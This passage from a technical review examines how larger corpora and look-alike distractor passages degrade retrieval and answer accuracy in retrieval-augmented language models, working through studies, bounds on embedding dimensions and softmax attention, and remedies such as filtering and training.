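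That experiment measured only the search results. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *M-RAG*, measured the effect on the answer. They used questions about long narratives and started with a corpus containing only the document each question was about. They then added other documents from the same benchmark in steps, keeping the question, the answering model and the amount of retrieved text the same. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

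With ordinary chunks of 128 tokens, F1 fell 45%, from 0.131 with the right document alone to 0.072 with the full corpus. The benchmark has only 200 questions on these narratives, so a few hundred documents at most were enough to cause this drop. The documents are all of the same kind, and, as with clause 17, a passage from the middle of a story may not name the document it belongs to.

With Sun and colleagues' own method, the larger corpus lowered F1 much less, from 0.151 to 0.134, a loss of 11%. A language model reads each document beforehand and writes short descriptions, typically 19 or 20 tokens long, of what someone might ask about it. The search compares the question with these descriptions, and the system gives the answering model a longer piece of evidence linked to the best matches. So how much a larger corpus lowers the score depends partly on how the system indexes it. However,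 the scores are low even with the right document alone, and F1 doesn't distinguish an invented answer from one taken from the wrong story or a refusal to answer.

The largest increase in corpus size was in *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The original corpus, built for 830 difficult research questions, had 100,195 documents. Some had been checked by people as evidence for the answers, and others were pages that web searches had returned for parts of the questions. To test whether this corpus was big enough for reliable conclusions, the researchers added millions of educational web pages, bringing the total to 9,771,311 documents. They describe the new corpus as roughly ten times larger, but it is almost a hundred times larger.

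The table gives results for BM25 and two embedding models. Recall is the percentage of evidence documents that appear among the first 5, 100 or 1,000 results, and NDCG@10 is also on a scale of 0 to 100 here. Each cell gives the figure for the original corpus, then the figure for the enlarged one.

| Measure | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | ReasonIR-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in first 5 | 1.2 → 2.2 | 14.5 → 11.6 | 12.2 → 8.6 |
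| Recall in first 100 | 4.7 → 8.0 | 47.7 → 37.6 | 43.6 → 30.7 |
| Recall in first 1,000 | 13.6 → 19.4 | 76.7 → 64.2 | 73.9 → 56.3 |
| NDCG@10 | 1.6 → 3.1 | 20.3 → 16.4 | 16.8 → 11.8 |

The embedding models could not improve as the corpus grew, because a vector search scores each passage against the question without regard to the rest of the corpus. A new document can push an evidence document down the ranking but can't lift it. BM25 is different because it weights each word by how rare it is in the corpus. In a simplified version, a word that occurs in $n$ of $N$ documents has a weight of $\log(N/n)$. If an archive holds 1,000 leases and all of them contain "tenant", the word has a weight of zero. Adding 9,000 invoices without the word raises its weight to about 2.3, which helps the search distinguish leases from invoices, but not the lease for unit 12 from the lease for unit 21.

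Chen and colleagues think BM25 improved because the larger corpus gave better estimates of how rare each word is. This is plausible because many of the original pages came from searches related to the questions, so the questions' words were probably unusually common in them. BM25 still performed far worse than the embedding models.

The same table allows a rough test of the constant-probability assumption. If the new pages had competed as strongly as the original ones, an evidence document's rank number would have grown about 97-fold, and only documents formerly in the top ten or so would have stayed in the top thousand. Qwen3's recall in the top thousand would then have been between 14.5% and 47.7%, but it was 64.2%. Interpolating between the recall figures on a logarithmic scale suggests that rank numbers typically grew by a factor of only 2.5 to 4. On that estimate, almost ten million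 general web pages lowered recall about as much as 150,000 to 300,000 more pages of the original kind would have.

Chen and colleagues also had two language models search both corpora and answer the questions. With the Qwen3 embedding model, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% on the smaller corpus to 7.1% on the larger one, or from 86 correct answers to 59. With BM25, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. Search-R1's accuracy changed in the same directions, but by less. The recall figures count all the added pages as irrelevant because nobody had judged them. Some may have contained useful evidence, but not enough to prevent the drop in correct answers with embeddings.

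Both models were weak searchers. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, while GPT-5 made more than twenty on the original corpus and answered 70% of the questions correctly with the same embedding model. Chen and colleagues give no results for GPT-5 on the enlarged corpus. An agent that searches repeatedly might recover when millions of extra documents make its first page of results worse, but this experiment doesn't show how often.

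### A mathematical limit on vector search

All these failures could in principle come from poor training, in which case a better embedding model would avoid them. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on systems that represent each document by a single vector, and this limit applies however good the training is.

Let there be $n$ documents, each with a vector of length one in $d$ dimensions, meaning a list of $d$ numbers. Take any set of $k$ documents. A query vector $u$, also of length one, retrieves that set with margin $\gamma$ if every document in the set scores at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. The theorem says that if some query vector retrieves each possible set of $k$ documents with this margin, then

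$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ documents.

The proof starts from the fact that any two different sets of the same size each contain a document that the other lacks. The query vectors for the two sets must rank those two documents in opposite orders, each by a clear margin, which is possible only if the vectors are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$, so comparing volumes gives an upper bound on the number of query vectors.

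With a margin of $\gamma = 0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider about normal in practice, an embedding model needs at least 33 dimensions to be able to retrieve every possible set of ten documents from a corpus of 10,000, 52 for a corpus of a million and 81 for a billion. Embedding models commonly have several hundred to about 4,000 dimensions. The bound becomes a practical obstacle for larger sets, since retrieving every possible set of 1,000 documents from a million requires at least 3,296 dimensions.

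The manager's question needs only one document. With $k=1$, the bound for a million documents is only six dimensions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a vector search to miss clause 17. The theorem matters more for a question such as "Which leases allow pets and have a break clause?", whose answer could be almost any set of leases. Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee success. When Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly to retrieve every possible pair of documents, with no language involved, they needed several times more dimensions than the theorem requires. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would suffice for about 4 million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million.

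They also built a test called LIMIT, in which a retriever searches 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes to answer questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct documents, drawn from a set of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their first hundred results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. Even when the corpus held only those 46 documents, the best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, made no mistakes.

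LIMIT is weaker evidence for the theorem than it first appears. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough to represent the 46-document version, and the models they tested have at least 1,024, so something other than a shortage of dimensions must have caused the failures. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) says later studies attribute them to general failures of learning, or to relevant documents being drowned out by the rest. The paper also reports that embedding models often perform far below what the arrangement of the document vectors would allow on realistic benchmarks too.

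*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) finds that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound also grows logarithmically with $n$ when $k$ is fixed. The number of dimensions may still affect crowding. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier research in which short vectors produced more false matches as the index grew, and deteriorated faster than the very long, mostly empty vectors used in keyword methods. For a question with a single gold passage, though, how a model learned to place its vectors seems to matter much more than how many dimensions they have.

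### More documents, more answers

The crowding calculation assumes that there is one gold passage and that every added passage is a distractor. This is usually false for public facts. Many web pages name the soft drink once sold with the slogan "Obey your thirst", and a larger sample of the web contains more of them. If one of those pages matches the wording of the question especially well, it can reach the top ten even if many distractors were added with it.

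Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, measured the effect of corpus size using 264 million English web documents, which they divided at random into twelve parts of about 22 million each. They made one part searchable, then two, and so on up to twelve. At every size, the system retrieved ten documents, split them into chunks and gave the model the eight best chunks, so the amount of text the model read hardly changed.

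Models gave better answers with larger corpora. On one set of questions that people had typed into Google, a model with 8 billion parameters matched the reference answer exactly 30.2% of the time with one part of the corpus and 35.8% with all twelve. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 16.7% to 25.1%. A 4-billion-parameter model with two parts did better than the 8-billion-parameter model with one. Most of the improvement came from the first few parts, and adding more than about five made little reliable difference.

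To explain the gains, Ning and colleagues counted how often at least one of the eight chunks contained the exact text of the correct answer. This became more common as the corpus grew. They also took the questions a model had got wrong without documents, measured the share it got right with them, and divided this by the share of all questions whose chunks contained the answer. The ratio stayed about the same at every corpus size. The models therefore got no better or worse at using the passages, and the gains came from receiving the answer more often.

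This count would be misleading for the lease archive. The string "sixty days" would count as a hit even in another unit's lease, so the measure could rise as the archive grew even if the search found clause 17 less often. It seldom matters which page supplies a fact about the world, but a passage from any other lease is useless for finding unit 12's notice period, and another thousand leases won't include a second copy of the right one. An email or summary sheet that repeats the term could help if it is accurate. Ning and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to company collections, where they suggest selecting documents carefully instead of adding ones that are unlikely to help.

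An earlier study, *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024), found much the same pattern on public questions. The researchers assembled 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and other text, and gave models the three best passages for each question. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose steadily with the size of the corpus. A 7-billion-parameter model with fewer than 100 billion tokens to search did better on these questions than a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family without retrieval. On questions from medical exams, only the weaker of the two models clearly benefited from a larger corpus. Shao and colleagues suspect that those questions depend more on reasoning and that their corpus had too little medical text. They also mention that an earlier web corpus of 90 billion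 tokens did not always outperform Wikipedia alone, which was less than a tenth of the size.

Both studies measured correct answers, not hallucinations. A wrong answer and an admission that the passages don't contain the answer both score zero. The gains still show that a larger corpus doesn't necessarily make a system less accurate, at least when the added documents repeat the facts people ask about.

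### When retrieval worsens but faithfulness does not

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) measured both retrieval and faithfulness as a corpus grew. Their experiment addresses whether corpus size increases hallucination more directly than the others do. They built a testing framework called LASAGNA and a corpus of medical abstracts, financial advice, scientific papers, debate arguments and Wikipedia passages. They enlarged the corpus in steps from about 5,000 documents to 200,000 by adding documents from the same sources.

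Before doing so, they tried 167 combinations of settings for eight stages of a RAG system, including the embedding model, the document splitting method and the checks on the answer. Improvements to retrieval often overlapped. The three that worked best separately were predicted to raise NDCG@10 by 47% together, but a system with all three gained only 17%. Improvements to faithfulness added up much better, with a predicted gain of 28% and an actual gain of 32%. Across matching configurations, retrieval quality and faithfulness had almost no correlation ($r=-0.01$), so systems that found the right documents were no more likely to give answers faithful to what they retrieved.

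For the experiment on corpus size they used four complete systems:

- SPEED has a small embedding model with 384 dimensions and no keyword search.
- STANDARD has a larger embedding model with 1,024 dimensions and writes its answer directly.
- BALANCED has the same embedding model as STANDARD, but keeps more chunks, merges related ones after the search, and checks its answer in up to three rounds.
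- MAX-RELIABLE also has that embedding model and the repeated checks, in a heavier and slower design.

On 93 retrieval questions, NDCG@10 fell by 0.115 for SPEED and 0.055 for STANDARD with each tenfold increase in the corpus. Both declines are close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected from the crowding calculation when questions vary widely in difficulty. The estimated declines for BALANCED and MAX-RELIABLE were 0.015 and 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero. Those results can fairly be called flat, but with considerable uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for MAX-RELIABLE includes a decline of 0.061, slightly steeper than the estimate for STANDARD. The best choice of system also changed with corpus size. STANDARD scored higher than BALANCED at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but lower from 25,000 onward, and was 13.7% behind at 200,000.

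Levy and colleagues tested the answers on a separate, smaller set of questions. GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers. To judge an answer, it split the text into claims and checked whether the retrieved passages supported each one. The faithfulness score is the proportion of claims the passages supported. Exact match is the proportion of answers identical to a reference answer, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles.

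| System | Faithfulness at 5,000 | At 25,000 | At 200,000 | Exact match at 5,000 | At 25,000 | At 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.463 | 0.093 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| STANDARD | 0.739 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.093 |
| BALANCED | 0.911 | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.132 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| MAX-RELIABLE | 0.916 | 0.838 | 0.843 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that faithfulness does not decline as the corpus grows. This is a reasonable reading of the results from 25,000 documents upward for every system except SPEED. It is harder to defend over the whole range, since three of the four systems had lower faithfulness at 200,000 documents than at 5,000. But the 5,000-document results may not be comparable with the rest. They exactly match the results of an experiment for which the paper lists a different mixture of questions from the set it lists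 for the larger sizes.

The faithfulness scores of different systems aren't directly comparable either, because the systems used different instructions for writing answers. On the same questions at 100,000 documents, longer answers scored 0.16 to 0.18 higher on faithfulness than single-sentence answers. The trend within each system is therefore more informative than the gap between STANDARD and BALANCED.

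Crowding can lower retrieval quality and increase wrong-source answers without affecting the faithfulness score, because the judge compares the answer only with the passages that the search returned. If the clause from unit 21 that names no unit takes clause 17's place in the top ten, the answer "thirty days" gets full marks for faithfulness although it comes from the wrong source.

Levy and colleagues favour the more benign explanation that a larger corpus covers more information, so when the gold document drops out of the results, another document may contain the same content and support a correct answer. Ning and colleagues found this effect on the web. Levy and colleagues also mention two less favourable possibilities. The model may give safer, vaguer answers when the passages are noisy, or the passages and answers may become vaguer together, which would raise faithfulness without making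 the answers more useful. They say that people would have to assess how specific the answers are at each corpus size to tell these explanations apart.

Exact match gives some evidence against the benign explanation. If other documents had fully replaced the missing ones, the number of correct answers should have held steady, but exact match was lower at 200,000 documents than at 5,000 for all four systems. The measure is strict, since "The notice period is sixty days" doesn't exactly match "sixty days". The counts are also small. The scores correspond to a set of 43 questions, so STANDARD's fall from 0.163 to 0.093 is a change from seven exact matches to four. BALANCED and MAX-RELIABLE each stayed at three between 25,000 and 200,000 documents.

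Levy and colleagues also had a language model check whether the supposed distractors in 100 question-distractor pairs were in fact relevant. It rated none as relevant and nine as partly relevant. Some of the added documents may still have contained answers, because zero out of 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and even a far lower rate among 195,000 added documents would leave a few that could answer any given question. The check also used the retrieval questions and distractors from the original 5,000-document corpus, so it can't show where the answers at 200,000 documents came from.

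## Why similar passages draw the model away from the right one

A model can give the wrong notice period even when the search has returned clause 17. The AI company Seekr tested this kind of error with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which are similar from year to year, like successive leases of one unit. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Seekr gave two models the right statement alone, then the right statement with similar ones from other years, and then whatever a search across all the statements returned. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

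| Model | Right statement alone | With other years added | Search across all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 85.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5% | 87.5% | 30.4% |

Adding the other years reduced Llama's correct answers by eight and Qwen's by four. The last column shows a much larger fall, which Seekr attributes mostly to the search choosing the wrong record. That column isn't fully comparable because it covers only the questions that the models answered. Distraction by similar documents was the smaller problem here, but a better search wouldn't solve it because the model already had the right document.

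### A limit on accuracy as rivals multiply

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, derive a limit on accuracy from softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares. They reduce the model to a single attention calculation over one gold passage and $N$ rivals, with these quantities:

- $S_\star$ is the gold passage's score, which is never higher than $\gamma$.
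- $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ are the rivals' scores, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the shares favour high scores. In the ordinary softmax formula it is 1.
- $\rho$ is the smallest share of attention that lets the model make proper use of the gold passage.
- $a_0$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach below that share, for instance by guessing or from model memory.

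The mean of 0 is only a reference level, so $\gamma$ measures how far the gold passage can score above an average rival. Its share of attention is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{S_\star/\tau}}{e^{S_\star/\tau} + e^{Z_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{Z_N/\tau}}$$

Consider a single rival with score $Z$. Leaving the other rivals out of the denominator can only raise the gold passage's share, so the true share is at most $1/(1+e^{(Z-\gamma)/\tau})$. This falls to $\rho$ when $Z$ reaches

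$$b = \gamma + \tau \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

If the model needs half of its attention on the gold passage, $b$ equals $\gamma$, and a rival draws the model away by matching the gold passage's best score. If the model needs only a tenth and $\tau$ is 1, the rival must score 2.2 higher than the gold passage's best score.

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $x$. One rival stays below $b$ with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, and because the scores are independent, all $N$ do so with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$. The gold passage can get enough attention only if they all stay below $b$, so the probability $P$ that it gets enough is no greater than this. Accuracy is at most 1 when the gold passage gets enough attention and at most $a_0$ when it doesn't. The overall accuracy $A_N$ therefore satisfies

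$$A_N \le P + a_0(1-P) = a_0 + (1-a_0)P \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$$

If $a_0 = 0$ and $b/\sigma = 3$, each rival has a 0.00135 chance of reaching $b$, and accuracy can be at most about 0.99 with 10 rivals, 0.87 with 100 and 0.26 with 1,000. The calculation is much like the crowding calculation for search with only one place available, because a single strong rival is enough to cause failure.

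A larger margin for the gold passage raises the limit. For the limit to allow 90% accuracy with $a_0 = 0$, $b/\sigma$ must be about 2.3 with 10 rivals, 3.7 with 1,000 and 5.2 with a million. In general the required margin grows as

$$\gamma \ge \sigma\sqrt{2\log N} + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a term that stays bounded as $N$ grows. This growth is slow. Going from 1,000 rivals to a million takes only another 1.5 standard deviations. But if the margin stays fixed, accuracy eventually falls to $a_0$, however large the margin is.

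### How far the assumptions hold

Notice clauses in leases written from one template share most of their words, so their scores probably rise and fall together rather than independently, and 300 of them may have the same effect as a much smaller number of clauses with independent scores.

Ghaffari and colleagues checked the assumptions in two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They hid a sentence containing a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences and measured how much attention each filler sentence received. With 100 filler sentences, statistical tests rejected the assumption that these attention scores were independent in both models. Extreme scores were also more common than in a normal distribution.

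The highest standardized score among 100 filler sentences averaged 3.02 in Gemma and 2.96 in Llama. These averages are higher than independent, normally distributed scores would produce, since the highest of 100 such scores averages about 2.5. The formula $\sqrt{2\log N}$ gives 3.04, close to the measured values, but it is accurate only for very large $N$ and overestimates the maximum at $N = 100$. Gemma still gave the right code in all 30 trials.

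The assumption that one passage decides the answer holds for a question about clause 17, unless an accurate email in the context repeats the sixty days. The model then has two chances to find the right answer. A question that depends on several clauses is harder, because mistaking a similar passage for any one of them could make the answer wrong.

The threshold $\rho$ is probably the least realistic part of the theorem. A model runs many attention calculations in each layer, and one may pick out clause 17 when the others don't. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a diagnostic, not a calibrated prediction for any particular model.

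$N$ counts only the effective rivals, meaning passages with a real chance of scoring close to the gold passage, not all the tokens or passages in the context. The 2019 lease of unit 12 adds at least one rival, but a hundred plumbing invoices might add none.

### Why the first hard distractors matter most

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, keep the length of the context fixed and replace easy distractors with hard ones. Their analysis also starts from softmax. Let the gold passage have $T_g$ tokens and the distractors $T_d$ tokens, with a proportion $p$ of the distractor tokens in hard distractors. Suppose that an easy token scores $\Delta_e$ below a gold token and a hard token scores $\Delta_h$ below it. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so an easy token has $e^{-\Delta_e}$ times the weight of a gold token, and a hard token has $e^{-\Delta_h}$ times the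 weight. Dividing by the gold passage's total weight gives its share of attention:

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,w_e + p\,w_h}, \qquad w_e = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e}, \quad w_h = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h}$$

The question and the instructions add a constant to the denominator, omitted here. The paper's own definitions leave out the division by $T_g$, which changes the numbers but not the argument. Writing $D(p)$ for the denominator, the first and second derivatives are

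$$\alpha'(p) = -\frac{w_h - w_e}{D(p)^2}, \qquad \alpha''(p) = \frac{2(w_h-w_e)^2}{D(p)^3}$$

Hard tokens weigh more than easy ones, so the gold passage's share falls as hard distractors replace easy ones, but more and more slowly (the first derivative is negative and the second is positive). Each replacement adds the same amount to the denominator, which is a large proportional increase when there are few hard distractors and the denominator is small, but makes little difference once the denominator is large.

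Gao and colleagues measured the margins in the attention calculations in Llama-3.1-8B that respond most strongly to the gold passage, about 1–2% of the total. Easy distractor tokens scored roughly 7 to 10 below the gold passage, and hard ones 2 to 3 below. The average gap between the two kinds was 5.83, which gives a hard token about $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ times the weight of an easy one. If a tenth of the distractor text is hard, that tenth has about 97% of the distractors' total weight.

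The gap narrowed from 8.0 when hard distractors made up 1% of the distractor text to 4.1 when they made up 90%. As a result, the gold passage's share falls more steeply at first than it would if the margins were constant.

### Attention share and accuracy

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy separately because a convex curve for attention doesn't guarantee the same curve for accuracy. They used four sets of questions, with 200 questions for each combination of length and mixture. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search found for the question, excluding any that contained the answer. The easy distractors repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky.

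The table gives accuracy at 128,000 tokens on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The second column is an illustration calculated from the attention formula, not a measurement. It assumes 1,000 distractor tokens per gold token, a hard margin of 2.5 and an easy margin of 8.33.

| Hard share of distractors | Calculated attention share | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
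|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 55.5% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 91.5% |
| 1% | 49% | 35.0% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 11% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 45.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% | 3% | 29.5% | 66.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 23.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% |

Accuracy falls fastest as the first hard distractors are added, as the attention analysis suggests. The first 10% of them account for between 50% and 82% of the total fall, depending on the model. They would account for 10% if every hard distractor did equal harm.

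Llama-3.1-8B answered 62% of the questions correctly when every distractor was hard, although the formula gives the gold passage only about 1% of the attention. If the formula is roughly right, the model can use a passage that receives very little attention, and any threshold $\rho$ must be low. Accuracy fell when Gao and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature, even though this should have given the gold passage a larger share of the attention. They think it fell because the model had learned to work at the original temperature.

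The "first drop" in their title is also larger than it sounds, because 10% of a 128,000-token context is around a hundred hard distractors of about 100 to 150 tokens each. The first 1%, or about ten passages, barely affected the two mid-sized models. In a 4,000-token context, 10% is only about three passages, and that proportion didn't lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy.

The pattern was less regular when random Wikipedia passages replaced the repeated sentences. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 69.0% with only random distractors and 69.5% with only hard ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the random passages alone caused much of the drop in accuracy. With no hard distractors in the context, the model scored 68.0% with the repeated sentences and 44.5% with the random passages.

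### Which resemblances confuse a model

Ghaffari and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find one fact in text from a novel. The text also contained several decoys, sentences that stated other values in the same phrasing as the true fact. The model was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten each with 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoy values.

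This is weak evidence for the theorem. A model with a constant accuracy of 80% would get ten out of ten about 11% of the time, so the apparent drop may be chance. The plateau also doesn't match a limit that keeps falling as rivals are added, unless $a_0$ is very high. Ghaffari and colleagues had to set $a_0$ at 0.78 to fit their curve. A simpler explanation is that most of the added sentences were ordinary prose from the novel and weren't effective rivals.

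Another experiment kept the length at about 20,000 tokens and varied the distractors. Each prompt had 300 records, one of which answered a question about a fictional character, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were about unrelated objects or other kinds of facts from the same fictional world. When all the records had the form "X's castle is Y", Claude answered 32 of 36 questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 58 of 60. When the other characters also shared Stannis's surname, Claude got 32 of 32 right and GPT-4.1 got 59 of 60.

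Records of identical form lowered accuracy more than records with similar names, which is surprising because the latter had the same form too. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that first names remained a useful cue. But Claude's four errors against none could easily be chance, especially since more than a third of its runs failed for technical reasons and were left out of the results. The models may also have learned some of the answers from the novels during training. Only Claude's drop in accuracy from the unrelated records to those of identical form was statistically significant.

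The most dramatic result came from Gemma-3-4B on the secret-code task. Ghaffari and colleagues kept 50 distractor sentences in the context and varied how many were copies of the sentence containing the code, with only the number changed. They ran 15 trials at each setting. The bottom row shows the accuracy expected from picking one of the candidate codes at random.

| Decoys among 50 distractors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
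|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a few confusable decoys cause most of the harm. But the results are also about what random choice would produce, and the model could do little but guess, because when two sentences give different codes in the same words, nothing in the wording shows which is right. The experiment therefore measures ambiguity more than distraction. It corresponds to a prompt in which several notice clauses don't name their units.

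When the distractors contained codes in the same format but with a different label, such as "backup code", even this small model was right every time. Labelling notice clauses with their unit and year could prevent the same kind of error.

### Distractors written for the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on eleven existing benchmarks for reasoning, alignment, tool use and question answering from documents. They gave the models each question alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard distractor that a language model had written for that question. They removed distractors that would have helped.

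The effect of the hard distractors varied widely by benchmark and model. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on one set of questions that require combining documents and from 87.3% to 37.4% on another, but only from 65.6% to 64.0% on a third document benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 fell much less on the first two sets, from 70.0% to 63.3% and from 80.0% to 67.2%. Random documents lowered Gemini's scores on those two sets by only two or three points.

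Lee and colleagues report performance drops of up to 80%, using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model with the largest drop, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.8% on one tool-use test with hard distractors. The ordinary average of its eleven scores still falls by about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also grouped distractors by how similar they were to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractors didn't produce longer outputs, so they infer that the extra reasoning came from the models treating similar distractors as useful information. In a separate test with simple arithmetic problems, a small Qwen model gave more attention to distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the attention explanation but doesn't show that attention caused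 the errors, because the extra attention could instead result from the model already having gone wrong.

### Removing the rivals

Gao and colleagues tested filtering out hard distractors before the model answers as a remedy, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started with 131,000 tokens in which 80% of the distractor text was hard and the rest was random Wikipedia passages, then removed hard passages in steps until 27,000 tokens remained. In a second test, they started with 20% hard distractor text and removed only random passages.

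Cutting the text to 47,000 tokens raised accuracy by nearly the same amount in both tests. Removing hard passages worked better only in the final step, when they fell to 3% of the distractor text in that test and rose to 97% in the mirror-image test. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the recovery came from the shorter context. The mirror-image test is good evidence for this because accuracy improved while the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens throughout. A theory that counts only effective rivals doesn't readily explain that result, so length probably has an effect of its own.

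In a further test, they removed both kinds of passage in equal proportion, keeping hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80% of the distractor text. Accuracy rose along similar curves in all three cases. This test is less informative about length because the number of hard distractors also fell, to about a fifth of the original number.

Gao and colleagues advise developers to put precision ahead of recall, that is, to keep misleading passages out even at the risk of losing some useful ones. The risk is that the filter discards clause 17. Ghaffari and colleagues examine this trade-off with what they call a retrieve-then-reason gate, a search within the context that keeps only $K$ passages for the model to read. Suppose the gate loses the gold passage with probability $\eta$, and that accuracy is then at most $a_0$. The limit on accuracy becomes

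$$a_0 + (1-\eta)(1-a_0)\,\Phi(b/\sigma)^K$$

Their own version adds $\eta$ to the limit. This is mathematically valid, but the limit then rises as the gate loses more evidence, which hides the harm of losing it. With $a_0 = 0$ and $b/\sigma = 3$, a gate that cuts 1,000 rivals to 16 but loses the gold passage a fifth of the time raises the limit from 0.26 to 0.78. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a search keeps the passages most like the question, and these are the strongest rivals.

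To test the gate, they gave 100 HotpotQA questions to GPT-4.1 in contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. They compared its accuracy with the full context to its accuracy with only the top 16 passages from a keyword search. In the longer contexts they also tried larger values of $K$, chosen so that the search would usually keep both paragraphs each question needed. The accuracy figures are exact matches with the reference answer.

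| Context length | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, 16 passages | Both paragraphs among the 16 | Accuracy, larger $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 65% | 65% | 92% | not tested |
| 128,000 | 59% | 64% | 86% | 62% ($K=64$) |
| 256,000 | 59% | 58% | 82% | 64% ($K=128$) |
| 512,000 | 57% | 59% | 79% | 64% ($K=192$) |

The gate made no measurable difference up to 32,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, on the questions for which it kept both needed paragraphs, accuracy was 71% with 16 passages and 59% with the full context. But the gate dropped a needed paragraph for 21 of the 100 questions, which cancelled most of the benefit. Keeping 192 passages reduced those losses to 7 questions and made accuracy seven points higher than with the full context (95% confidence interval 0 to 14 points), with a prompt still only about a twentieth of its original length. These results favour a moderately generous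 filter over a very strict one.

Developers can also train the model to resist distraction. Lee and colleagues found that prompting and reorganizing the context did little, and that training on example answers usually made results worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better, especially when it also rewarded the model for picking out the useful information before answering. With hard distractors, the combined reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when only the final answer was rewarded.

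### Whether these errors are hallucinations

Ghaffari and colleagues inspected GPT-4o's six wrong answers, found that each was a decoy value from the text, and concluded that none was a hallucination. Under the broad definition that Maynez and colleagues use for summaries, all six would count as hallucinations, because no sentence in the text supported the value as an answer to the question. The hallucination rate across the experiment's 40 trials is therefore either zero or 15%, depending on the definition.

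The case for calling these errors hallucinations is stronger when the search finds the gold passage than when it misses it. If the context includes a clearly labelled clause 17, the model has what it needs to answer correctly, and a reader with the same passages can prove that "thirty days" is wrong.

A reader can catch a wrong answer more easily when the model cites the correct record. In the test with fictional characters, GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even when its answer was wrong, so comparing the answer with the cited record would have exposed the error. Claude cited the correct record in 88.9% of cases with identical forms, the same as its accuracy. If its wrong answers came from the records it cited, they would match those records, and a reader would have to notice that the record was about someone else.

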